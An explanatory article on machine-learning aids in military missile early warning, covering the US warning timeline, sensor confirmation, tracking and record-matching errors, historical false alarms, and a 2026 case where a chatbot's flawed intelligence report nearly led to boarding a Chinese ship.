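# Machine-learning decision aids in military early warning: false alerts and the problem of checking them in time

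## What does a warning system do, and where does machine learning enter it?

Military early warning means detecting an attack soon enough to respond. The best-known warning systems detect nuclear missiles. Crews in command centres assess data from satellites, radars and intelligence agencies, and their judgement goes to a political leader. Software has helped process the data since the 1950s. A warning aid is software that helps people decide whether an attack or other threat is under way, but does not order a response. An alert is the aid's message to its operator that a threat is present.

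A warning aid can fail by issuing an alert when no threat is present (a false alarm) or by issuing none when a threat is present (a missed attack). Engineers can make a system more sensitive so that it misses fewer attacks, but it will then raise more false alarms. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, accepts this trade-off in its 2011 instruction on missile warning. The instruction describes the rate of "anomalous" reports as adjustable and adds that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". The Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law, and Hayes (2026) reviewed it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*.

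STRATCOM may have since replaced the instruction, and much of the equipment is secret. But the American warning chain is better documented than any other country's, and the documents are detailed enough to follow a single launch through it.

### One launch, step by step

If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, an infrared satellite detects its hot exhaust plume about a minute later. The motor burns for four to seven minutes, and then there is no plume to detect. These figures come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), an unofficial timeline by a former missile launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command.

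Software links successive hot-spot readings into a track, because one reading is not enough to identify a missile. The system treats the linked readings as one moving object and uses them to work out a launch point and a heading. When two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the system can locate it in three dimensions. According to Hayes, STRATCOM rates its regional warning coverage of an area as fully working only where this stereo view exists. The instruction also uses the term "double release" for a tracking error in which a station reports one real missile under two track numbers.

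The next step is to identify the object. A classifier is a program that assigns a reading to one of a fixed list of classes, such as missile, aircraft or background. Many classifiers attach a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. STRATCOM divides the job into detection and discrimination. Detection means picking a launch out of a background that includes aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not. The system should detect a Russian test launch into an empty range, then rule it out as a threat during discrimination.

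About four minutes after launch, warning crews at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are on their way. This is a human judgment, not a classifier's score, though it may draw on one. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president and a conference of commanders and advisers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an escalating series of such conferences. The early ones assess the warning data, later ones coordinate a response as the evidence strengthens, and the last oversee the sending of orders.

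Meanwhile, the missile climbs into view of large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain. The radars measure its path in mid-flight, their crews confirm the attack or fail to, and computers revise the predicted points of impact. Blair describes the whole sequence as follows.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence |
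| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and assemble the conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon transmits it and launch crews authenticate it |
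| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Computers log much of this as it happens. STRATCOM's instruction provides for a communications processor that tracks and logs every message. It also discards duplicates, which occur because the same report travels over a fast link and a slower, hardier one. The log is part of an audit trail, the stored record of a system's inputs, processing steps, outputs and user actions.

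### How many minutes there are

The crew has three minutes, from minute one to minute four. Ideastream Public Media (2017) also reported that a team in Colorado has three minutes to tell a real missile from a false alarm, but Blair was a source for that report too, so it is not independent confirmation.

Published estimates of the missiles' total flight time agree. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, puts it at around 30 minutes for long-range missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines near the American coast. Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary much more. The same service cites analysts who allow less than ten minutes, and Blair's table gives about seven. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, after setting aside time for officers to assess the attack and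 for the launch itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the time needed to launch (two minutes for land-based missiles, twelve for submarines), so detection, assessment and briefing must also fit within that maximum.

Blair's schedule assumes a flight of about half an hour. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes, a briefing that ends at minute ten and the five minutes he allows for passing on and authenticating an order take up the whole flight, leaving the president no time to think. Either the earlier steps must be shortened or the president gives up the option of launching before the missile lands.

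The deadline applies only to firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president can wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might well survive an attack. Critics of such a prompt launch want to make waiting the only option. Its defenders reply that no president would mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack in today's conditions. That reply depends heavily on ambiguous data being recognized as ambiguous.

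### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The chief safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics must confirm an attack warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives radar and infrared satellites as the standard pair.

The reasoning is about shared causes of error. An infrared sensor responds to heat and light, so a bright reflection can pass for a plume, as sunlight did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A reflection off a cloud gives a radar nothing to track. A radar has its own sources of confusion, such as satellites crossing its beam, and those do not look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor. In symbols, the chance that both raise a false alarm about the same event is

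P(both false) = P(infrared false) × P(radar false, given infrared false).

If, for illustration, each sensor errs on one event in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both err together on one in a million. If half of the infrared errors had a cause that also misled the radar, both would err together on one event in two thousand, so adding the radar would only halve the error rate. A second infrared satellite cannot replace the radar because the same glare may reach both satellites, although their stereo view locates a plume better. Requiring both sensors to agree also misses more attacks: if each independently caught 95 in 100, both would catch only about 90.

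In Blair's table, radar confirmation comes between minutes 10 and 15, after the crews have stated their confidence and the president has had a first briefing. The conference therefore opens on infrared evidence alone, and Hays likewise thinks satellite indications by themselves might be enough to wake the president. Dual phenomenology therefore does much less to prevent a false initial alarm than to prevent a mistaken decision to launch.

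Warning coverage also has gaps. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays notes that this leaves the country more exposed from that side. Satellites might be the only sensors to detect an attack from the south. Blair judges that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

Regional commanders have chosen a different balance because a short-range missile may land within minutes. They follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, which favors a fast report over an unambiguous one, and they accept, in words Hayes quotes from the instruction, "the increased likelihood of false event reports". In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report. In a crisis the site commander may cut this to one, which removes the check when a false report would do most harm. Regional and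 strategic warning use the same satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that a fault in this shared equipment could spread from one to the other.

### Warning of an attack in preparation

Another kind of warning concerns an attack that has not yet begun. It rests on intelligence, such as photographs of missile bases, intercepted messages, and reports that mobile launchers have left their garrisons. STRATCOM's instruction defines "strategic warning" as notice, probably from intelligence sources, that hostilities may be imminent. Under this definition, the notice can come minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand. Herbert Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, objected that the definition combines two ideas with very different timescales. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) prefers the term "pre-tactical warning" for signs of impending action, and values such warning because it gives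 leaders more time to consult and weigh options.

Warning aids are used both to detect missiles in flight and to judge whether an enemy is preparing to attack, and the typical errors differ. In detecting missiles, an aid typically mistakes something else hot or fast for a missile. In judging preparations, it may have every fact right and still reach a false conclusion, for example by mistaking an exercise for a mobilisation or counting two reports of one convoy as two convoys. Analysts have far more time to check a warning about preparations, but they can't use radar to confirm an intention as they can a missile. The mistake can also take longer to discover. A false missile warning is disproved within half an hour, when no missile arrives, but a mistaken belief that an enemy is preparing to strike can last for weeks and shape how crews interpret everything else.

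Hays describes a scenario in which intelligence reports indicate that Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles, while satellites detect ambiguous heat signatures and Arctic radars pick up unusual reflections. Nobody has launched anything, but the command system has already moved to its most sensitive posture. If a machine-learning aid overstated the evidence of dispersal, a misreading of the satellite and radar data would be easier to believe.

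### Fixed rules and learned models

Warning systems used automation long before machine learning. Hays traces it from SAGE, the 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data, through the first missile-warning radars, which automatically filtered cluttered returns, to 1970s satellites that recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume. These programs follow fixed rules. An engineer writes down the conditions a reading must meet, the same input always produces the same output, and an officer who doubts the result can look up the rule. A machine-learning model derives its criteria from examples, and no one can look them up in the same way. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could predict and verify. They describe missile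 early warning as still rule-based, with human operators validating what the rules pick out. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, called the existing systems "semi-automated" as late as November 2026.

NORAD's Pathfinder is the clearest case of newer methods in service. It performs fusion, the combining of several sources into one assessment. Data from military, commercial and government sensors used to sit in separate systems, so no one at NORAD had the whole picture. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors, and according to Mishra and Reiner it has let operators assess threats faster. Their account relies on NORAD's own reports and gives no figure for accuracy. The Space Force has accepted FORGE, new software for processing infrared satellite data, into operations. Space Systems Command, which bought FORGE, credits it with better accuracy and faster threat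 detection but does not describe it as machine learning, so it would be a mistake to count it as such.

Other projects are further from use on the watch floor. Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Aviation Week, in *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, reported that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought threat-identification tools in September 2026.

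Intelligence analysis has adopted machine learning faster than missile detection has. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data, and the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in its 2026 war against Iran. Language models fit most naturally in this part of warning, which deals with preparations for an attack, because they can summarise and connect written reports. It is less clear how far they have entered nuclear warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those agreements cover research and the evaluation of models' risks, so they show that the government is interested but are weak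 evidence about what warning centres use. Hays, writing some months later, found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command's policy was to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Congress had already declared, in the defence law for 2025, that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. At the command's 2026 symposium, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI among its modernisation efforts, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM: modernization effort ‘once-in-every-other-generation’*. Cotton's policy extends to the warning crews because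 it covers actions that inform the president's decision. But it doesn't limit how much of a crew's information about an event comes from a model, so a crew can be in the loop and still get most of its information from one.

### China and Russia

China has fielded the sensors for a comparable chain: several large phased-array radars and a set of infrared satellites. These could support a counterstrike before the first enemy warheads explode. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably does not require the radars and satellites to agree. Their evidence is the Chinese technical literature, in which researchers with military affiliations propose machine-learning systems that merge measurements from many sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Such a verdict may well be more accurate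 than any single sensor, but it makes it hard to see whether infrared and radar each detected the missile, which is what dual phenomenology requires.

Richter and Tom concede that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence, and research papers are not a reliable guide to what an army has installed. Several researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Still, Chinese authors seem to worry more about missed attacks, which a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found to be their main concern. Richter and Tom list signs that would change their minds, including separate algorithms for each type of sensor and a purely advisory role for fused outputs, but they find few of these signs in published work.

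Saltini and colleagues describe Russia as having, like the United States, a large warning system of Cold War design that links hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space. There is too little public evidence to say whether Russia's system uses machine learning.

### The case for the aids

Advocates of machine learning first point to the number of launches and the amount of data that people must assess. Hayes cites a figure of between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, while combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. Crews must track and classify each missile and judge where it is going. Agahi argues that analysts may be unable to work through the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis, and General Cotton made much the same point about surveillance data. Software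 also avoids the fatigue that crews face on long shifts, when nearly every event turns out to be harmless.

The more ambitious claim is that machine learning would reduce false alarms. Agahi suggests that a model could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a failed sensor from odd patterns in the readings. Detecting such failures matters because technical faults have caused several past nuclear false alarms. Hays argues that clearer warning data from a well-designed system would also leave time for longer conferences with more participants. Some Chinese analysts expect the same gain.

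All of this is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. Public counts for the early 1980s show how many events reached each level of conference, with only six going as far as a threat assessment conference. Hayes knows of no current equivalent. Without one, nobody outside the system can tell how many events the crews now dismiss each day, or whether a new aid has reduced the number of false alarms.

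## How do records that do not belong together become one threat?

Before a warning aid can judge what an object is, its software must decide which readings concern the same object, a step engineers call association. Analysts do the same with written intelligence when they decide that two reports are about one ship or one army unit. The typical error is a data mismatch, in which the software or the analyst treats records about different things, times or settings as if they belonged together. A mismatch is hard to notice because every record may be accurate.

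### From readings to a track

A radar or an infrared satellite delivers separate readings, each with a time and a position. A tracking program typically strings them together in three steps:

1. Predict where the object should be now, from its last position and speed.
2. Accept only the readings that fall within a tolerance of that prediction, because neither the prediction nor the sensor is exact.
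3. Choose the best match among the accepted readings and update the track with it.

The tolerance usually depends on the expected error. If ẑ is the predicted position, z the reading and σ the typical size of the combined error, a program might accept a reading when

|z − ẑ| ≤ 3σ.

If the errors follow a bell curve, this rule keeps 99.7% of the object's own readings. But it tests only whether a reading could have come from the object, so a reading from something else nearby will also pass.

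Prediction goes wrong when an object turns, or when two objects cross. At the crossing point both predictions fall in nearly the same place, and the program may continue one aircraft's track with the other's readings. What the crew had learned about the first aircraft, such as where it took off, is then attached to the second. Reassigning track numbers can cause the same confusion, as it did aboard the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988, when the number first given to an Iranian airliner was later given to another aircraft.

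A tracking program is especially likely to join unrelated readings when it starts a new track. It can't estimate an object's speed from one reading, so it must accept any second reading that lies within the distance a missile could have travelled in the time between them. Suppose two stationary flashes occur 30 kilometres and ten seconds apart. If the program joins them, it records one object moving at three kilometres a second, a plausible speed for a missile partway through its burn. Requiring a third and fourth reading in line with the first two prevents most of these errors but delays the alert.

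A wide tolerance lets in strays. If unrelated readings are scattered at random with density d, the chance that at least one falls inside an area A is

P = 1 − e^(−dA).

With one stray record per 1,000 square kilometres and a tolerance of three kilometres in every direction, the area is about 28 square kilometres and the chance that a stray falls inside it is 3%. If the sensor then loses the object for a while, the object's predicted position becomes less certain and the program has to widen the tolerance. At twelve kilometres, the area is sixteen times larger and the chance is 36%.

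A program that joins the closest track and reading first can show an object that does not exist. Suppose two tracks have predicted positions at 0 and 3 kilometres along a line, and the sensor gives readings at 2 and 6. The first reading belongs to the first track and the second to the second. The program joins the reading at 2 to the prediction at 3, because they are only one kilometre apart. If the tolerance is four kilometres, the remaining reading at 6 is too far from the first track, so the program opens a new track there and the screen shows three objects instead of two. A program that compares whole sets of pairings would get this right, because the distances add up to 5 kilometres in the correct set and 7 in the wrong one. It can still fail if the sensor missed one of the objects, because the best available pairing may be wrong.

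Mistakes at any of these steps tend to persist. Once the program accepts a wrong reading, it predicts the object's next position from it, so it searches in the wrong place and is likely to pick up the wrong object again. Some trackers keep several possible pairings and use later readings to choose among them. This works well when there is time, but a missile-warning crew has only three minutes.

### The same error in written records

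A ship's manifest, an intercepted message and a port record have no positions to predict, so analysts and their software compare the ship's name, the type of cargo and the date instead. These comparisons also need a tolerance, because Chinese and Persian names have several English spellings, cargo descriptions are vague, and a ship may sail days after the date on its papers. A search that allows for these differences will find many genuine matches that an exact search would miss, but it will also accept records about other ships.

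How many it accepts depends on how many it looks through. Suppose that among records unrelated to the ship in question, 1 in 50 has a similar enough name, 1 in 10 a similar cargo and 1 in 10 a nearby date. If these coincidences are independent of one another, 1 unrelated record in 5,000 will pass all three tests. That sounds strict. But a search through 10,000 unrelated records will then turn up

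10,000 × 1/5,000 = 2

spurious matches on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%.

So a search of this size would probably turn up a record with the right name, cargo and date even if the files held no genuine match. If they do hold one, the search will return about three candidates, and the analyst will have to work out which one is right.

| Unrelated records searched | Chance that each seems to match | Spurious matches on average | Chance of at least one |
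|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

Wider searches therefore need stricter tests. To keep the chance of a spurious match at about 5% when searching 10,000 records, the test can wrongly match only about 1 record in 200,000, which is forty times stricter than 1 in 5,000. Searching ten times as many records requires a test ten times stricter again. A unique identifier, such as the registration number that a merchant ship keeps when its name changes, can provide this strictness on its own. Without one, making the test stricter also excludes more genuine records that have a misspelled name or a wrong date.

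Assuming that the criteria are independent usually makes the test look more reliable than it is. Ships on one route tend to carry the same goods in the same season, so a record that matches on cargo is more likely than average to match on date. If half the records that match on name and cargo also match on date, the rate of spurious matches rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the same search yields ten of them.

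### What a language model adds

When an analyst asks a language model about a ship, a search program often picks out passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then combines them into one continuous text. No separate association step, with a tolerance that someone could look up or tighten, checks whether the passages describe the same ship, so "the vessel" in one passage may be a different ship from "the vessel" in the next.

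In an invented example, a model draws on three accurate passages. A ship's manifest lists industrial valves. An old report says that a ship with nearly the same name once carried goods for a weapons programme. A technical article explains that some valves are suitable for enriching uranium. The model might write that the vessel, which has carried goods for a weapons programme before, is now transporting valves suitable for enrichment. An analyst who asks for references will get a correct one for each part of that sentence, but none will show that the two ships are the same or that the valves on the manifest are the kind used for enrichment.

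Models also produce statements with no basis in any source, called hallucinations. An analyst can catch a hallucination by looking for its source and finding none, but catching wrongly matched records requires opening two sources and checking whether they concern the same thing. The finished summary seldom includes the number of records searched, so the reader cannot work out how many coincidences to expect.

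### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two sources said military aircraft were already in the air.

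An analyst in special operations command had started with intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. According to Lillis and Cohen, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the material on board. For the write-up the analyst went back to AI, which put the result into the usual format of an intelligence report, and then distributed it. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had made it and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

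The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer may be cautious about an answer that is recognizably from a chatbot, but a report in the usual format looks like the work of analysts who have compared their sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, likewise thought that the familiar format had made flawed analysis look conventional. Unless someone told them, the officers planning the boarding had no reason to think that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

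CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference between the two may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The published accounts do not explain what made officials look again, or whether any rule required them to. Without the chatbot's inputs, outsiders cannot tell whether it joined the manifest to records about another shipment, misread an ambiguous entry or made something up. CNN's report uses the word "hallucination", but the chatbot combined open and secret sources, which fits a data mismatch equally well.

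Officials have said little. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's (2026) article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, cited Shen Yi of Fudan University on the risk of putting speed ahead of verification.

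The most substantial response came from Congress. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that they demanded standards under which "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none can guarantee the absence of human errors. The senators' letter relied on press reports, and IANS noted that their material did not independently establish what had happened. The case therefore still rests on anonymous sources, though several of them agree on the main events.

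Nuclear specialists had worried about this route before. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argued that language models posed a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear command suggested. He thought their output could enter general assessments and from there reach nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution. He asked for explicit disclosure whenever an assessment that supports nuclear options draws on generative AI. Disclosure would have told the officers planning the boarding where the identification came from, but someone would still have had to check the manifest.

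CNN's sources said the government has no common standard for verifying what such tools produce. One said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Several said younger analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools uncritically, and some older officials complained of pressure to produce reports faster. These accounts don't provide an error rate, and a single near miss that became public can't show whether analysts with chatbots make more mistakes of this kind than analysts without them.

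### Data from another time or setting

A record can describe the right place but be out of date. Press reports blame outdated data for the February 2026 strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not exchange data. That case involved targeting, not warning. In warning, the best-documented mismatches involve data from the wrong setting, where a live system treated test data as real.

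The older cases that follow are useful even though none involved machine learning. Investigators had access to the equipment and published their findings, and the errors arose in handling data, which every modern aid must also do.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass missile raid on North America. Senior officers convened a threat assessment conference, the level just below the one that brings in the president. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, found that simulated data had inadvertently entered the live computer system. Newspapers at the time blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion and says the data came from tests of software that simulated a Soviet attack.

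A simulated attack is particularly dangerous to confuse with a real one because its designers make it realistic. The missiles come from plausible places, in plausible numbers, and their tracks are consistent with one another, so the data will pass any check of whether they look like an attack. Nothing reliably marked the data as simulated or kept them out of the operational computers. NORAD chose the second remedy and built a separate facility in Colorado Springs for developing and testing software.

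At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based Soviet missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received indications of submarine-launched missiles as well. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off before the alert ended.

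The cause was a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that put NORAD's results into message form. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the command posts received what looked like reports of an attack. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same configuration to find the fault, the error recurred and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

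Hardware failure started these alarms, but the message format turned the failure into an alert. If the line check had used a different format, a stray 2 would have been a nonsensical character in a maintenance message. NORAD later changed the format. It also added programs that compared each outgoing message with its input, and a display that let staff see for the first time what their system was sending to the rest of the command.

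The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, and their reasons are instructive:

- The sensors had detected nothing. Some satellite and radar data reached each command post directly as well as through NORAD, and the missiles appeared only in the data from NORAD.
- The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce.
- Different command posts saw significantly different things.

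The last two reasons would have helped little in 1979, because a simulation follows a sensible pattern and may show everyone the same picture. Comparison with the sensors works in both cases. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to compare data received directly from the sensors with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the bomber force. This guards against errors in the computers that combine the sensors' data. Dual phenomenology does not cover such errors by itself, because a crew that reads only the combined result will not see that neither sensor has detected anything.

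Senators Hart and Goldwater thought that in a real sense the total system had worked properly in 1980, since people had caught the machine's error and prevented anything irrevocable. In the 2026 case of the chatbot and the Chinese ship, officials also stopped in time, but the false report went uncorrected until aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready. The officers in 1980 had a separate line to the sensors and resolved the matter in minutes. Even so, the two senators were uneasy about the air of confusion that followed after the crews had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

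NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but the figure is uncertain because nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. The count is firmer for the most serious alerts, the threat assessment conferences. Officers convened four of these from the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980. Two followed real events, a spent rocket body nearing re-entry and a Soviet training launch. The other two followed the November and June alarms, which came from data that no sensor had produced.

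GAO judged that the alarms of November and June had been preventable. It did not think this of alarms set off by real objects, because no system can cover every exception. But Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would contain them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The Soviet leadership had by then complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. In 1985, after NORAD's repairs, GAO testified that false events were still occurring and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. If two command posts routinely process the same data differently, a disagreement between their displays, which was one of the clues in 1980, is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

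### RYaN: many weak signs added together

The Soviet Union also combined unrelated records. In the early 1980s the KGB ran an operation called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. Officers abroad watched for such things as lights burning late in government offices and unusual blood drives, while a computer model in Moscow weighed the overall balance of power. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the model used some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political elements to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent, and the KGB regarded 40 percent as a critical threshold.

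The model did no learning. People chose its elements based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. Its weakness is that a sum of weighted indicators does not reflect whether the indicators are related, so a late night at a ministry and a blood drive can raise the same total even though neither is connected to a plan of attack.

Combining many indicators can produce a false alert when they share a harmless cause. If each of 1,000 indicators looks alarming on one day in twenty for some harmless reason, 50 will look alarming on an average day. If those reasons are independent, the count will usually stay between about 36 and 64, and a count of 80 would be very rare. But harmless causes are often shared. A large military exercise keeps officials late at work, moves aircraft and increases radio traffic at the same time, and may push the count far past 80. An analyst who assumes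 independence will read that day as overwhelming evidence of an attack.

The way the reports were collected had a related flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described how his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even when they did not believe in the threat. Their reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears. Someone who asks a chatbot to look for evidence of a weapons shipment risks a milder version of this, because the question determines which records the search will bring together.

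### Where the errors have been counted

The nearest public figures on how often software joins the wrong readings come from nuclear-test monitoring. The test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air. Signals from one explosion or earthquake reach many stations at different times, and software must group them from among thousands of others. Much as a tracker does, it starts with a possible event at some place and time, predicts when the signals should reach each station, and collects those that arrive close to the predicted times. Unrelated signals sometimes fit by chance, and the software then reports an event that never happened.

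Analysts review the automatic bulletins, which makes the errors measurable. They have discarded roughly half of the events in the last of the automatic bulletins, and the software has missed about three in ten of the events they confirmed. These error rates are high for a mature system dealing with well-understood physics. Most of the errors involve weak events, where only a few stations detect a signal and a chance combination of signals is easiest to mistake for a real event.

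In the 2010 paper *Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference*, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues presented NET-VISA, a program that compares whole explanations of the data instead of collecting signals that fit within fixed tolerances. Each explanation is a list of events, with some signals assigned to them and the rest treated as noise. The program calculates how probable the observed signals would be under each explanation, using past data on where events occur, how reliably each station detects them and how often it records noise. It then searches for the most probable explanation.

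The method also treats missing detections as evidence. If an event of the supposed size should have reached ten stations and only three recorded anything, the other seven are evidence against the event. An older program that mainly searches for signals that agree may accept the three and ignore the rest. SAC and the Pentagon reasoned the same way in June 1980, when they concluded that the numbers on their screens were false because the sensor data showed no missiles.

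In the developers' tests, NET-VISA missed about half as many events as the software then in use, and it found some that the analysts had missed. The first result is harder to interpret because misses were counted against the analysts' bulletin. The analysts build that bulletin partly from the automatic one, so it may favour the older software and omit real events that neither they nor the software noticed. The organisation has since begun to show NET-VISA's suggestions to its analysts, who still decide what goes into the final bulletin.

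Those analysts have days to review an event, and they can estimate the program's probabilities from many thousands of confirmed earthquakes and explosions. A missile-warning centre has many examples of test launches and small wars but none of a nuclear attack. The part of its model that describes an attack must therefore come from assumptions, or from simulations like the one that reached NORAD's live computers in 1979.

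## How does a sensor reading get classified as something it is not?

Software can correctly group readings into one track and still misidentify the object. Sensors record heat, echoes, directions and speeds, and a classifier must infer the cause from those measurements. Different causes can produce the same measurements, so a classifier can be wrong even when the sensor works perfectly.

### What the sensors measure

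An infrared warning satellite measures brightness. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how designers make a missile's exhaust stand out from other bright things. The satellites observe narrow infrared bands, at about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide from a rocket motor glow strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb light in these bands, so little reflected sunlight reaches the satellite and the Earth looks dark. This absorption also delays detection, because it hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, or 30 to 40 in the longer band.

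This protection depends on the height of the reflecting surface. Sunlight crosses the absorbing air twice, on its way down to a cloud and on its way back up. If a fraction τ of the light survives each crossing, the fraction that survives both is

τ × τ = τ².

If 1% of the light survives each crossing to or from a low cloud, only 0.01% completes the round trip. If 50% survives each crossing for a very high cloud, 25% completes the round trip, which is 2,500 times as much.

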